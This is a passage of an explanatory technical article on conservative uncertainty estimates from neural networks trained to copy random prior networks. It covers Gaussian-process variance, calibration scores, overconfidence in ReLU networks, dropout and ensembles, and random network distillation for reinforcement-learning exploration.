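# Conservative uncertainty estimates from neural networks using random prior networks, and their use in reinforcement learning

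## What an uncertainty estimate claims and what would make it conservative

An uncertainty estimate is a number that indicates how far a prediction may be from the truth. Neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights that training fits to examples, do not come with a reliable one. Training constrains a network's outputs near the examples but leaves them largely unconstrained elsewhere, so a network can assign 99% confidence to a wrong answer when the input is unlike anything in its training data. Anyone who acts on a prediction, such as a doctor reading a scan, needs some signal that the input is unfamiliar.

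One family of methods estimates uncertainty by fixing a network with random weights, the *random prior*, and training a second network, the *predictor*, to copy its outputs on the training inputs. The predictor tends to copy well near the training inputs and poorly far from them, so its error can serve as an uncertainty estimate. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek et al., 2020) justifies this theoretically by showing that the estimate is, on average, at least as large as the uncertainty that a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm would report. This is the paper's meaning of "conservative", which is narrower than the everyday one.

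### Ignorance and noise

Someone waiting at an unfamiliar bus stop is unsure when the next bus will arrive, partly because she does not know the timetable and partly because traffic makes every bus a few minutes early or late. Her uncertainty about the timetable is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and more data can reduce it. A week of mornings at the stop would mostly remove it. The uncertainty due to traffic is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from noise in the outcomes themselves and more data of the same sort cannot remove it.

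The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the model, so it is unambiguous only once the model is stated. If the passenger had a live traffic map, part of the "noise" would become something she could have known. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, notes that measuring additional features can shrink the part that people call irreducible. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that an observer with full knowledge of a coin's physical state could predict a toss better than chance, even though a coin toss is the textbook example of pure chance.

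Even for a single model, researchers disagree about what to measure. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought and show two of them giving opposite answers on a small example. Suppose a model of a yes/no outcome has narrowed the probability of "yes" to two candidates, 0 and 1, with equal weight on each. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining candidates, but close to its minimum if it means how many candidates remain, because only two are left out of a continuum. Variance agrees with the first definition here, since it equals 0.25, the largest value possible for a quantity confined between 0 and 1.

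Variance is the relevant measure of uncertainty for random priors, and its use can be justified by considering the decision a prediction informs. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines uncertainty as the loss a forecaster expects after making the best available choice, so the measure depends on the loss function. Under squared error, the best guess is the mean of the forecaster's beliefs, and the expected loss is exactly their variance. If the forecaster instead reports a whole distribution and is scored with a logarithmic loss, the same reasoning gives entropy.

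More data from the same source cannot always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All the training data are at input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. A hidden bit determines the label at input 1 and has no influence at input 0. The label at input 1 is therefore as uncertain after a million training examples as before the first, though a single observation at input 1 would reveal it. None of this uncertainty is aleatoric, because knowing the hidden bit would remove it all. Young divides epistemic uncertainty into the part that more samples from the same source can remove and the part that only a different source can. The boundary is gradual in practice. If a fraction η of the samples falls at input 1, a dataset of n samples barely reduces the uncertainty there until η is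 around 1/n or larger. The second part is the one that matters for detecting unfamiliar inputs, so the "more data" that can reduce uncertainty has to include data from other sources.

### From a prior over functions to a posterior variance

A Bayesian model starts with a *prior*, a distribution that expresses what is plausible before any data arrive. Most accounts of Bayesian neural networks put the prior on the weights, but the weights matter only through the function they produce, so it is easier to think of the prior as a large collection of random curves. Observing a data point eliminates the curves that miss it or, if the observation is noisy, makes curves that pass far from it less probable. The remaining curves form the *posterior*. They run close together near the data and spread out further away. The *posterior variance* at a test input measures their spread there.

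For general priors the calculation is intractable. The great exception is the *Gaussian process* (GP), a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Two ingredients specify it: a mean function, which can be zero for simplicity, and a *kernel* $k(x,x')$, which gives the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$. Write $K$ for the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs, $k_*$ for the vector of kernel values between the training inputs and the test input $x_*$, and $y$ for the observed labels. Then, for noise-free observations, the posterior at $x_*$ is Gaussian with mean and variance

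$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^\top K^{-1} y, \qquad v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top K^{-1} k_* .$$

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas as the standard of comparison for neural networks. They are written here for a single test point and a zero prior mean. The first term of the variance is the prior variance at the test point, and the second is the amount by which the data reduce it.

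With one observation everything reduces to school arithmetic. Let the prior variance be 1 at every input, and let the correlation between the training input and the test input be 0.8. Then $K = 1$ and $k_* = 0.8$, so

$$v(x_*) = 1 - 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1 - 0.64 = 0.36 .$$

The standard deviation has fallen from 1 to 0.6. The posterior mean is 1.6 if the observed label $y$ was 2 and −0.8 if it was −1. The variance is 0.36 either way, because it depends only on the positions of the inputs, not on $y$.

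This is a slightly odd property, and the random-prior method depends on it. If the variance does not depend on the labels, then it should be possible to estimate it without them, for instance by learning to copy some made-up function on the same inputs. The price is that a surprising label does not raise the variance. A label of 2 is nothing remarkable under this prior and a label of 20 is absurd, yet both leave 0.36. (The property also requires a fixed kernel. People often tune the kernel to the labels, and then the labels get in by the back door.)

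How much a second observation reduces the variance also depends on its input's correlation with the first training input. Suppose the second input also has correlation 0.8 with the test point, and has correlation 0.5 with the first input. The variance then drops from 0.36 to about 0.15. If the two inputs were identical, the variance would stay at 0.36, because repeating a noise-free measurement adds no information. If every training input has zero correlation with the test point, the variance stays at 1 even after a million observations, which is roughly Young's example in GP form.

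Label noise changes the formulas only slightly. If each label has independent noise of variance 0.25, we add 0.25 to each diagonal entry of $K$, and the variance after one observation becomes 1 − 0.64/1.25, or about 0.49. This is still epistemic uncertainty about the function. The variance for the next noisy *label* at the test point also includes the aleatoric 0.25, for a total of about 0.74.

Choosing a network's weights at random amounts to choosing a function at random, so an untrained network is a draw from a prior over functions. This is why Ciosek and colleagues use the name "prior network" in their paper's title. As the layers grow wider, that prior approaches a GP. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, use the same name for an unrelated method, a trained classifier that outputs the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities.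 From here on, their networks are called *Dirichlet prior networks*, after the distribution they usually output, and "random prior" always means the untrained network that a predictor copies.

### Conservative is not the same as calibrated

An estimate $s^2(x)$ is *conservative* if it is never smaller than the posterior variance $v(x)$ of a stated Bayesian reference model, so $s^2(x) \ge v(x)$ at every input. In the one-observation example, an estimate of 0.40 is conservative and an estimate of 0.30 is not. An estimate of 1,000 is also conservative, for any dataset, but useless. A proof of conservatism is therefore of little use without evidence that the estimate also shrinks where data are plentiful. Ciosek and colleagues provide both a proof that their estimates are conservative and a result that they converge to zero as data accumulate.

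The term "conservative" is also used for approximate GPs. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) describes a method that saves computation by conditioning on only the nearest stored points, and proves that leaving points out can never lower the posterior variance. In the two-observation example, leaving out the second point raises the variance from about 0.15 back to 0.36, which errs on the safe side by overestimating the variance relative to the full calculation.

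An estimate that meets this definition is conservative only relative to the reference model, which may not deserve trust. Suppose the reference model assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the two inputs and the true correlation is 0.2. The correct posterior variance would be 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and the average squared error of the reference model's prediction would be 1.32. An estimate of 0.40 still satisfies the definition because it exceeds the reference model's posterior variance of 0.36, but it is less than a third of the actual average squared error. The main caveat to any theorem about conservative uncertainty seems to be that it justifies trusting the estimate only if there is separate reason to trust the reference model.

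A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, among 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct (*Calibration Meets Explanation*, 2022). Similarly, 95% intervals for a numerical prediction should contain the true value 95% of the time. Calibration is defined by these frequencies and doesn't require a Bayesian reference.

A conservative estimate will usually fail this test. If the correct posterior variance is 0.36 and the estimate is 0.64, the nominal 95% interval contains the truth about 99% of the time. Calibration is also an average over inputs, so a calibrated model can still be overconfident on some of them. For example, a classifier might report confidence 0.9 on each of 1,000 inputs, of which 900 are familiar and 100 are unfamiliar. If it is right on 855 of the familiar inputs (95%) and 45 of the unfamiliar ones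 (45%), it is right on 900 of the 1,000 and is perfectly calibrated. Yet its stated confidence is double its accuracy on the unfamiliar inputs, where a warning was needed.

### Two scores for testing estimates

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) puts a number on miscalibration. The evaluator sorts test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. With $|B_m|$ predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ in total, *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the formula as

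$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have average confidence 0.9 and 48 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.8. The other 40 have average confidence 0.6 and 26 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, where zero is ideal.

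Merging the two bins gives an average confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.74. The ECE halves to 0.04, even though the predictions haven't changed, because overconfidence in one group partly cancels underconfidence in the other. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) criticises ECE for depending on the number of bins and for using averages in place of individual predictions. The classifier above with 100 unfamiliar inputs would get a perfect ECE of zero.

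The usual score for uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs is the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC). The evaluator mixes familiar test inputs with *out-of-distribution* (OOD) ones, drawn from a different source than the training data, and checks whether the uncertainty estimate separates them. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. If three familiar inputs get uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs get 0.3 and 0.9, then five of the six pairs of one familiar and one OOD input are in the right order (0.3 against 0.4 is the exception), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

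AUROC depends only on how the uncertainties are ordered, so dividing them all by a thousand leaves the score unchanged, even though the estimates would probably no longer be conservative. A high AUROC also doesn't establish that an estimate measures epistemic uncertainty in particular. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and co-authors in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, and the supposedly aleatoric estimates detected OOD inputs about as well as the epistemic ones.

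### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a system, called an *agent*, to choose actions. At each step the agent observes a *state* (for a delivery robot, its position and battery charge), takes an *action* (turn left), and receives a numerical *reward* (a point for each parcel, minus a penalty for each minute). The action also leads to a new state, so accepting a lower reward now may lead to higher rewards later. A *value function* accounts for this by giving the total reward to expect from a state, or from an action in that state, usually with distant rewards discounted. The agent has to estimate these values from experience, and Osband and colleagues (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it also needs effective uncertainty estimates. One reason is *exploration*, which means trying actions whose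 value is still poorly known, in case they turn out better than the current favourite, even if this lowers the immediate reward. Epistemic uncertainty is the useful kind here, because the robot can learn more from a corridor it has never entered than from one with random delays that it has crossed a thousand times. The other reason arises in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent must learn from a fixed dataset collected by an earlier system and cannot try anything out. An action absent from the data may have a high estimated value only because no experience has corrected the estimate, so high uncertainty is a reason to avoid it.

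## Why ordinary networks, dropout and ensembles are overconfident

The probability a trained classifier gives to its most likely class is a rough estimate of its uncertainty. Two common alternatives take little extra work. *Dropout* switches off random units of the network and measures how much the prediction changes. A *deep ensemble* trains several networks on the same task from different random starts and uses their disagreement as the estimate. All three methods can greatly underestimate uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, and the causes differ enough that a fix for one usually doesn't help the others.

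### Confidence grows with distance from the data

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap $g$ between the logits, and the class with the larger logit gets probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$. A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88.

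Suppose a network has no bias terms (constants added at each layer) and its hidden units apply the *ReLU*, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying the input by 5 then multiplies every hidden unit and every logit by 5. The gap between the logits grows from 2 to 10, and the confidence rises from 0.88 to 0.99995 only because the input is further from the origin.

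Bias terms complicate the picture without changing the outcome, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. A ray from the origin cannot re-enter a convex region that it has left, so it crosses finitely many of them and then stays in the last one forever. There, the logit of class $k$ at the input $\alpha x$ is

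$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k ,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. As $\alpha$ grows, the constants stop mattering and the gap between the top two logits grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Confidence therefore tends to 1 along almost every ray. The proof requires that no two classes share the same vector $v_k$ within a region, which is a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

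Adjusting the softmax after training doesn't solve the problem. *Temperature scaling*, the usual fix for poor calibration, divides all logits by one number $T$. With $T = 2$, the gap of 10 becomes 5 and the confidence drops to 0.993, but multiplying the original input by 10 instead of 5 brings it back to 0.99995. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs would also accept these inputs, because their confidence is high.

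The theorem requires unbounded inputs, whereas pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so experiments are needed to show how much of this overconfidence occurs with images. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, about 99% or more still received a confidence above 95%.

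Without any scaling, the results are milder and less uniform. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on SVHN photographs of house numbers, and 0.83 on smoothed noise. The drop from 0.95 can help detect unfamiliar images, but 0.80 is far too high for house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The MNIST network did much better on noise, with an average confidence of 0.46 and an AUROC of 0.998.

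The softmax alone does not cause this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues show that in a *radial basis function* network, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points, all the logits approach zero far from those points, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities. For ReLU networks, they propose also training on noise images, with a penalty for confidence on each image or at the nearby point where confidence is highest. This raised the median factor for CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3, but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs also stayed at 0.764. Training on noise seems to help less with unfamiliar photographs than with noise.

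### A distribution over weights puts a ceiling on confidence

A different repair starts from the observation that a trained network uses a single setting of its weights, as if the data had determined them exactly. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace it with a Gaussian distribution centred on that setting. At a given input the logit gap then has a variance $s^2$ as well as a mean $m$, and averaging over the weights gives a confidence of roughly $1/(1+e^{-z})$, with

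$$z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, s^2}} .$$

Scaling the input of the bias-free network by $\delta$ multiplies $m$ by $\delta$ and, if only the last layer's weights are uncertain, multiplies $s^2$ by $\delta^2$. For large $\delta$, the numerator and denominator of $z$ grow at the same rate, so $z$ levels off and the confidence stays below a fixed limit.

The ceiling can still be high. If the gap of 2 in the earlier example has a variance of 1, the confidence is 0.84 at the original input and 0.95 at five times the distance, and it approaches 0.96 as the distance grows without limit. This limit is below 1, consistent with the theorem, but too high to serve as a warning. Raising the variance to 4 lowers the ceiling to 0.83, but also lowers the confidence at the original input to 0.78.

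Kristiadi and colleagues control this trade-off through the prior variance of the weights, which they tune to keep confidence high on held-out data and low on noise images. The method works well with two classes. For a pair of CIFAR-10 classes, it reduced average confidence on noise scaled up a hundredfold from 98.9% to 50.6%, where 50% is ideal. Under the approximation above, it also leaves the two-class decision boundary unchanged, so accuracy is unaffected. However, for a pair of MNIST digits, it lowered confidence on test digits from 99.9% to 79.4%.

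The theory covers only two classes. With all ten MNIST digits, the version that treats just the last layer still gave 99.9% confidence on noise scaled by 2,000, while a version that covers all layers, and needs more computation, gave 55.6%. On ordinary unfamiliar images, ranking improved only slightly, with the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs rising from 0.958 to 0.964. Noise images also guided the tuning, so the good results on scaled noise are somewhat less impressive than they look. The title's claim that the method "fixes" overconfidence holds for confidence tending all the way to 1, but is too strong for much else.

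### Miscalibration on familiar inputs

A network's confidence can also differ from its accuracy on the same kind of inputs it was trained on. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) made this widely known by comparing a 5-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The smaller network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The larger network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

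The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose a network already classifies every training example correctly with confidence 0.9, for an average loss of 0.105. Enlarging the logits until the confidence is 0.99 cuts the loss to 0.010 without changing any predicted label, so training keeps enlarging them. But on two-class test data where the network is right only 80% of the time, a confidence of 0.99 on every example gives an average loss of 0.93, compared with 0.50 for a confidence of 0.8, which matches the accuracy.

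Guo and colleagues observed a similar effect in a 110-layer network. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while it overfitted the logarithmic loss, so its classifications improved as its probabilities got worse. Greater depth and width, less *weight decay* (a penalty on large weights) and batch normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network during training, were all associated with worse calibration, although the paper doesn't claim to have shown causation. Temperature scaling, with $T$ chosen on held-out data, corrected most of the miscalibration on most datasets. It doesn't affect accuracy, because dividing all logits by the same positive number never changes which one is largest.

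The 2017 findings are out of date for image classifiers. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly with an expected calibration error of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016.

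The same networks looked better calibrated as the images became less familiar. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, the calibration error of the newer designs fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The improvement depends on the newer networks starting out underconfident. Hekler and colleagues found that unfamiliar images raise confidence relative to accuracy in every design, which at first brings an underconfident network closer to calibration. Recalibrating on familiar images removes that initial underconfidence, so unfamiliar images can then make the network overconfident. At the two most severe levels of image corruption, EVA's calibration error was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. The results also transferred poorly to four medical imaging datasets, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers,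 regardless of generation.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes language models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training on text. *Post-training*, which turns them into assistants through example conversations and reinforcement learning from human ratings, hurts calibration and pushes them towards overconfidence, even when accuracy improves.

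A change of objective probably explains part of this. Suppose the evidence makes answer A 60% likely and answer B 40% likely. Under the logarithmic loss used in the initial training, the best probability to give A is 0.6. If training instead gives one point for each correct answer, giving A a probability $p$ scores $0.6p + 0.4(1-p)$ on average, which is highest at $p = 1$. The probability then reflects which answer the model prefers rather than how likely that answer is to be right. Real post-training usually also penalises drifting far from the original model, which softens the effect. Benchmarks also encourage overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most of them give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

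Language models also tend to be overconfident when asked to state their confidence in words, perhaps because they imitate how people talk about certainty. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews the evidence for this. The paper itself finds that tuned models are overconfident particularly when they assess their own answers, and it proposes a correction that needs no retraining.

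However, reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's confidence in the tokens of its answer as the reward, and reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy on arithmetic and multiple-choice tasks. These tasks are fairly easy, so the method may not work as well on harder ones. Still, the result suggests that the choice of reward matters more than the use of reinforcement learning itself.

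### Dropout's spread does not shrink as data accumulate

Dropout was introduced to prevent overfitting. At each training step, it switches off each hidden unit with a fixed probability. *Monte Carlo dropout* also switches units off at random at test time, runs the same input through the network many times, and uses the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. Its appeal comes from an argument that randomly switching units off approximates sampling from a Bayesian posterior.

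A posterior must narrow as evidence accumulates. In the earlier Gaussian process example, with prior variance 1 and label noise of variance 0.25, one observation lowers the variance at the training input to 0.2, and a hundred observations there lower it to about 0.0025. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband et al.) proves that dropout produces the same uncertainty estimate in both cases if the hundred observations are copies of the first.

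1. Dropout training minimises the loss *averaged* over the dataset and over the random switching, plus a fixed penalty on the weights.
2. Repeating every example a hundred times leaves that average unchanged, so the same weights minimise it.
3. The switching probability is a setting that does not depend on the data, so the same weights produce the same spread.

Exact copies are a contrived case, as the paper admits, but the trouble isn't confined to them. Take the simplest possible task, estimating the mean of a random quantity with $d$ units whose outputs add up, each of which stays on with probability $p$. Osband and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the dropout predictions is then always the same multiple of their mean,

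$$\sigma = \mu \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{d\,p}} .$$

With 100 units and $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation is 0.1 times the size of the estimate. An estimate of 10 has a standard deviation of 1 and an estimate of 0 has a standard deviation of 0, whether they are based on three observations or three million. Because the spread depends on the size of the estimate and the design of the network, it is too small when data are scarce and the estimate is near zero, and too large once data are plentiful.

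The proof holds the weight penalty fixed, but the Bayesian reading of dropout requires the penalty to weaken as the dataset grows. This is a valid objection to the general lemma but not to the example, where the multiple of 0.1 holds for any penalty. Tuning the switching probability to the data is a more promising remedy. A method called concrete dropout does this, although Osband and colleagues note that it has no guarantee on how fast the spread approaches the right one.

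*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) similarly criticizes the shape of dropout's supposed posterior distribution. A network with two weights that dropout can switch off has only four possible settings, so the distribution consists of four isolated points, whose probabilities depend on an arbitrary dropout rate.

### Too little uncertainty between clusters of data

Dropout can also be overconfident in the gaps between training points. Suppose a GP with prior variance 1 has noise-free observations at two distant, uncorrelated inputs, and a test input midway between them has correlation 0.5 with each. The posterior variance is zero at the observations and 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5 at the midpoint. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that dropout in a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot produce this rise in variance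 between the observations for any setting of the weights.

The proof is short. If dropout leaves the inputs alone, the hidden units are fixed functions of $x$ and only the output weights $w_i$ vary. They vary independently, so their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b] ,$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, and $b$ is the output bias. Each squared term is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other, which makes it convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. A convex function on a line segment never exceeds the larger of its two end values. If the variance is 0.01 at both clusters, it is at most 0.01 everywhere between them.

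*Mean-field* approximations, which give each weight its own independent Gaussian, have a similar defect. Along certain line segments, such as those through the origin, the variance between the ends cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the ends, which is 0.02 here. Both methods have this limit because they assume independence, whereas correlated weights could contribute negative terms that allow the variance to rise between the ends. Foong and colleagues checked that the model itself doesn't cause the problem by running *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, a slow, near-exact sampling method, on the same network. It gave markedly more uncertainty between the clusters than at them, and agreed almost perfectly with the GP that describes very wide networks.

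The theorem doesn't apply to deeper networks, but they were still overconfident in these experiments. With two hidden layers, both approximations can in principle match any continuous mean and variance, but training did not find those solutions. Between two clusters of data, the approximate standard deviations were often about ten times too small, and adding layers didn't help. Even when Foong and colleagues started a network at a solution whose uncertainty rose correctly between the clusters, further training flattened the rise, which suggests that the training objective is partly responsible.

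Overconfidence causes practical problems in *active learning*, where a program repeatedly requests a label for the input it is most uncertain about. On a dataset about ship engines, Foong and colleagues started with 5 labelled points and let each method choose 50 more. The table gives the test errors for models with one hidden layer. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

| Method | Error with chosen points | Error with random points |
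|---|---|---|
| GP | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 0.94 | 0.15 |

Choosing which points to label based on uncertainty cut the GP's error to a third, but it made both approximations less accurate than choosing at random did. Dropout kept requesting labels from clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its uncertainty there did not fall. The one exception was dropout with three hidden layers, which did slightly better than random, with an error of 0.38 against 0.43.

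*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) disputes the pessimistic view of deep networks. It trained a three-layer mean-field network on a small synthetic dataset and found substantial uncertainty between the clusters, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives. It also tried a wide range of ways to balance the prior against the data, which may partly explain the different result. The one-layer result is a theorem, so this experiment doesn't affect it. The evidence for deep networks is mixed, and most of it comes from regression problems with few inputs.

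### Ensemble members can agree without evidence

A deep ensemble avoids both of dropout's defects, because its members can differ by any amount at any input and their spread need not stay constant. Its weakness is that all members train on the same labels, so they disagree only because of their random initial weights and, usually, the order of the training examples.

If the training loss is strictly convex, it has a single minimum, and training leads to it from every starting point. For example, an ensemble of lines through the origin, $y = wx$, might be fitted by least squares to one observation, $y = 2$ at $x = 1$. Every member ends with $w = 2$ and predicts 200 at $x = 100$, so the members' disagreement, which serves as the uncertainty estimate, is zero. A Bayesian model with prior variance 1 on the slope and noise variance 0.25 has a posterior variance of 0.2 for the slope and hence 2,000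 for the prediction, a standard deviation of about 45. The ensemble's estimate is not conservative compared with this model or any other with nonzero variance there.

Adding a second feature shows where an ensemble's disagreement normally comes from. Let $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with $x_2 = 0$ in all the training data. The data never affect $w_2$, so gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value, and the members disagree wherever $x_2$ is not zero. This disagreement is desirable, and it arises because the starting weights happen to act as a prior. With a little weight decay, the loss becomes strictly convex, and each member's $w_2$ shrinks to zero given enough training. The members then agree about the effect of $x_2$, even though it never varied in the training data. Guo and colleagues found that more weight decay improved calibration on familiar inputs, but it can also remove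 the disagreement that signals unfamiliar ones.

The loss of a real neural network isn't convex, and the members of an ensemble do reach different solutions. But their training loss doesn't favour disagreement where there are no data. Osband and colleagues demonstrate this with eleven points on a line, all labelled zero except the rightmost. A plain ensemble of small ReLU networks fitted the points exactly and showed almost no uncertainty anywhere. *Bootstrapping*, which trains each member on a different random resample of the data, produced uncertainty to the right, where the members had been trained on different labels. Uncertainty to the left remained almost zero, because the labels there were zero in every resample.

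This can stop a reinforcement learning agent from exploring. If the agent has received no reward so far, predicting zero for every state and action fits its experience perfectly, so all ensemble members may converge on that prediction, even for states the agent has never visited. The agent then has no reason to visit those states, because no member predicts a reward there and the members don't disagree. Adding more members doesn't help, and neither does bootstrapping. Some variation has to come from outside the data, for instance from a fixed random function added to each member, as in the randomized prior functions that Osband and colleagues propose.

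Ensembles remain in use despite these problems because they need no change to the network or the loss, their members can train in parallel, and averaging the members' predictions often improves accuracy. In the paper that criticises them, bootstrapped ensembles without any added prior still learned much faster than an agent that explores by taking occasional random actions. Researchers still study them as a serious option. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), which trained 420 classifiers, separately analyses ensembling and how best to calibrate an ensemble. Ciosek and colleagues compare random priors against ensembles on CIFAR-10, and Zanger and colleagues prove that in very wide networks the disagreement of an ensemble and the copying error of a predictor are equivalent. Disagreement among members is usually informative, though the zero-reward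 agent is a reason to distrust their agreement where data are missing.

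## Building the estimate: training predictors to copy random networks

Ensemble members all train on the same real labels. A random prior replaces these with its own outputs, which vary from input to input even if every real label is zero. In the earlier example with two features, where $x_2$ was zero throughout the training data, weight decay removed the ensemble's disagreement about $x_2$. If the random prior is $0.7x_1 + 1.3x_2$, a predictor trained to copy it on the same data, with the same slight weight decay, ends with a weight close to 0.7 on $x_1$ and zero on $x_2$. At the input $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the prior outputs 2.0 and the predictor outputs about 0.7. The squared error is about 1.69, which reflects the lack of information about $x_2$ in the training data.

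A single random function can also give a misleading estimate. If the prior's weight on $x_2$ had happened to be 0.1, the squared error would have been only 0.01. The method therefore averages over many random functions.

### The procedure

The method in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* has five steps.

1. Draw $B$ networks with random weights. These are the random priors $f_1, \dots, f_B$, each with $M$ outputs, and their weights never change.
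2. Run the training inputs through each prior and record its outputs.
3. For each prior $f_i$, train a predictor $h_i$ to reproduce the recorded outputs by minimising the squared error.
4. At a new input, run both networks of each pair and average the squared difference over the $M$ outputs.
5. Combine the $B$ errors into one estimate of the variance.

None of these steps uses the real labels. A separate network trains on the labels as usual and makes the actual prediction, and the pairs only supply its uncertainty. An engineer can therefore add the estimate to a network already in use, provided the inputs it was trained on are still available. The predictors need to train on those same inputs, because adding many unlabelled ones would lower the estimate where the prediction network has learned nothing.

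Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced an earlier form of the method, with a single predictor and random prior, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They used it to reward reinforcement learning agents for reaching unfamiliar states. *Random network distillation* (RND) measures a state's novelty by the predictor's squared error in copying the prior. Ciosek and colleagues allowed several predictor-prior pairs and added corrections for noise and for variation between pairs.

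Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a network's prediction error can be high:

- it has seen few similar examples;
- the target is partly random;
- the network lacks the information or the capacity to represent the target;
- training failed to find a good fit.

Of the possible causes of prediction error, only a lack of similar training examples is the epistemic uncertainty this method is meant to measure. A fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, so the target has no randomness, and a predictor of at least the same size can represent it. Poor training can still cause error, and it accounts for some of the failures described below.

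They also checked on MNIST that the error depends on the amount of relevant data. The training set mixed images of the digit zero with images of one other digit, in varying proportions but with a fixed total. The predictor's error on unseen images of the other digit fell as the number of training images of that digit rose. The test is small and the images are easy, but fixing the total separates the effect of more relevant data from the effect of more data overall.

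### From copying errors to a variance

Write $e_i$ for the error of pair $i$ at the new input $x_*$, averaged over its outputs:

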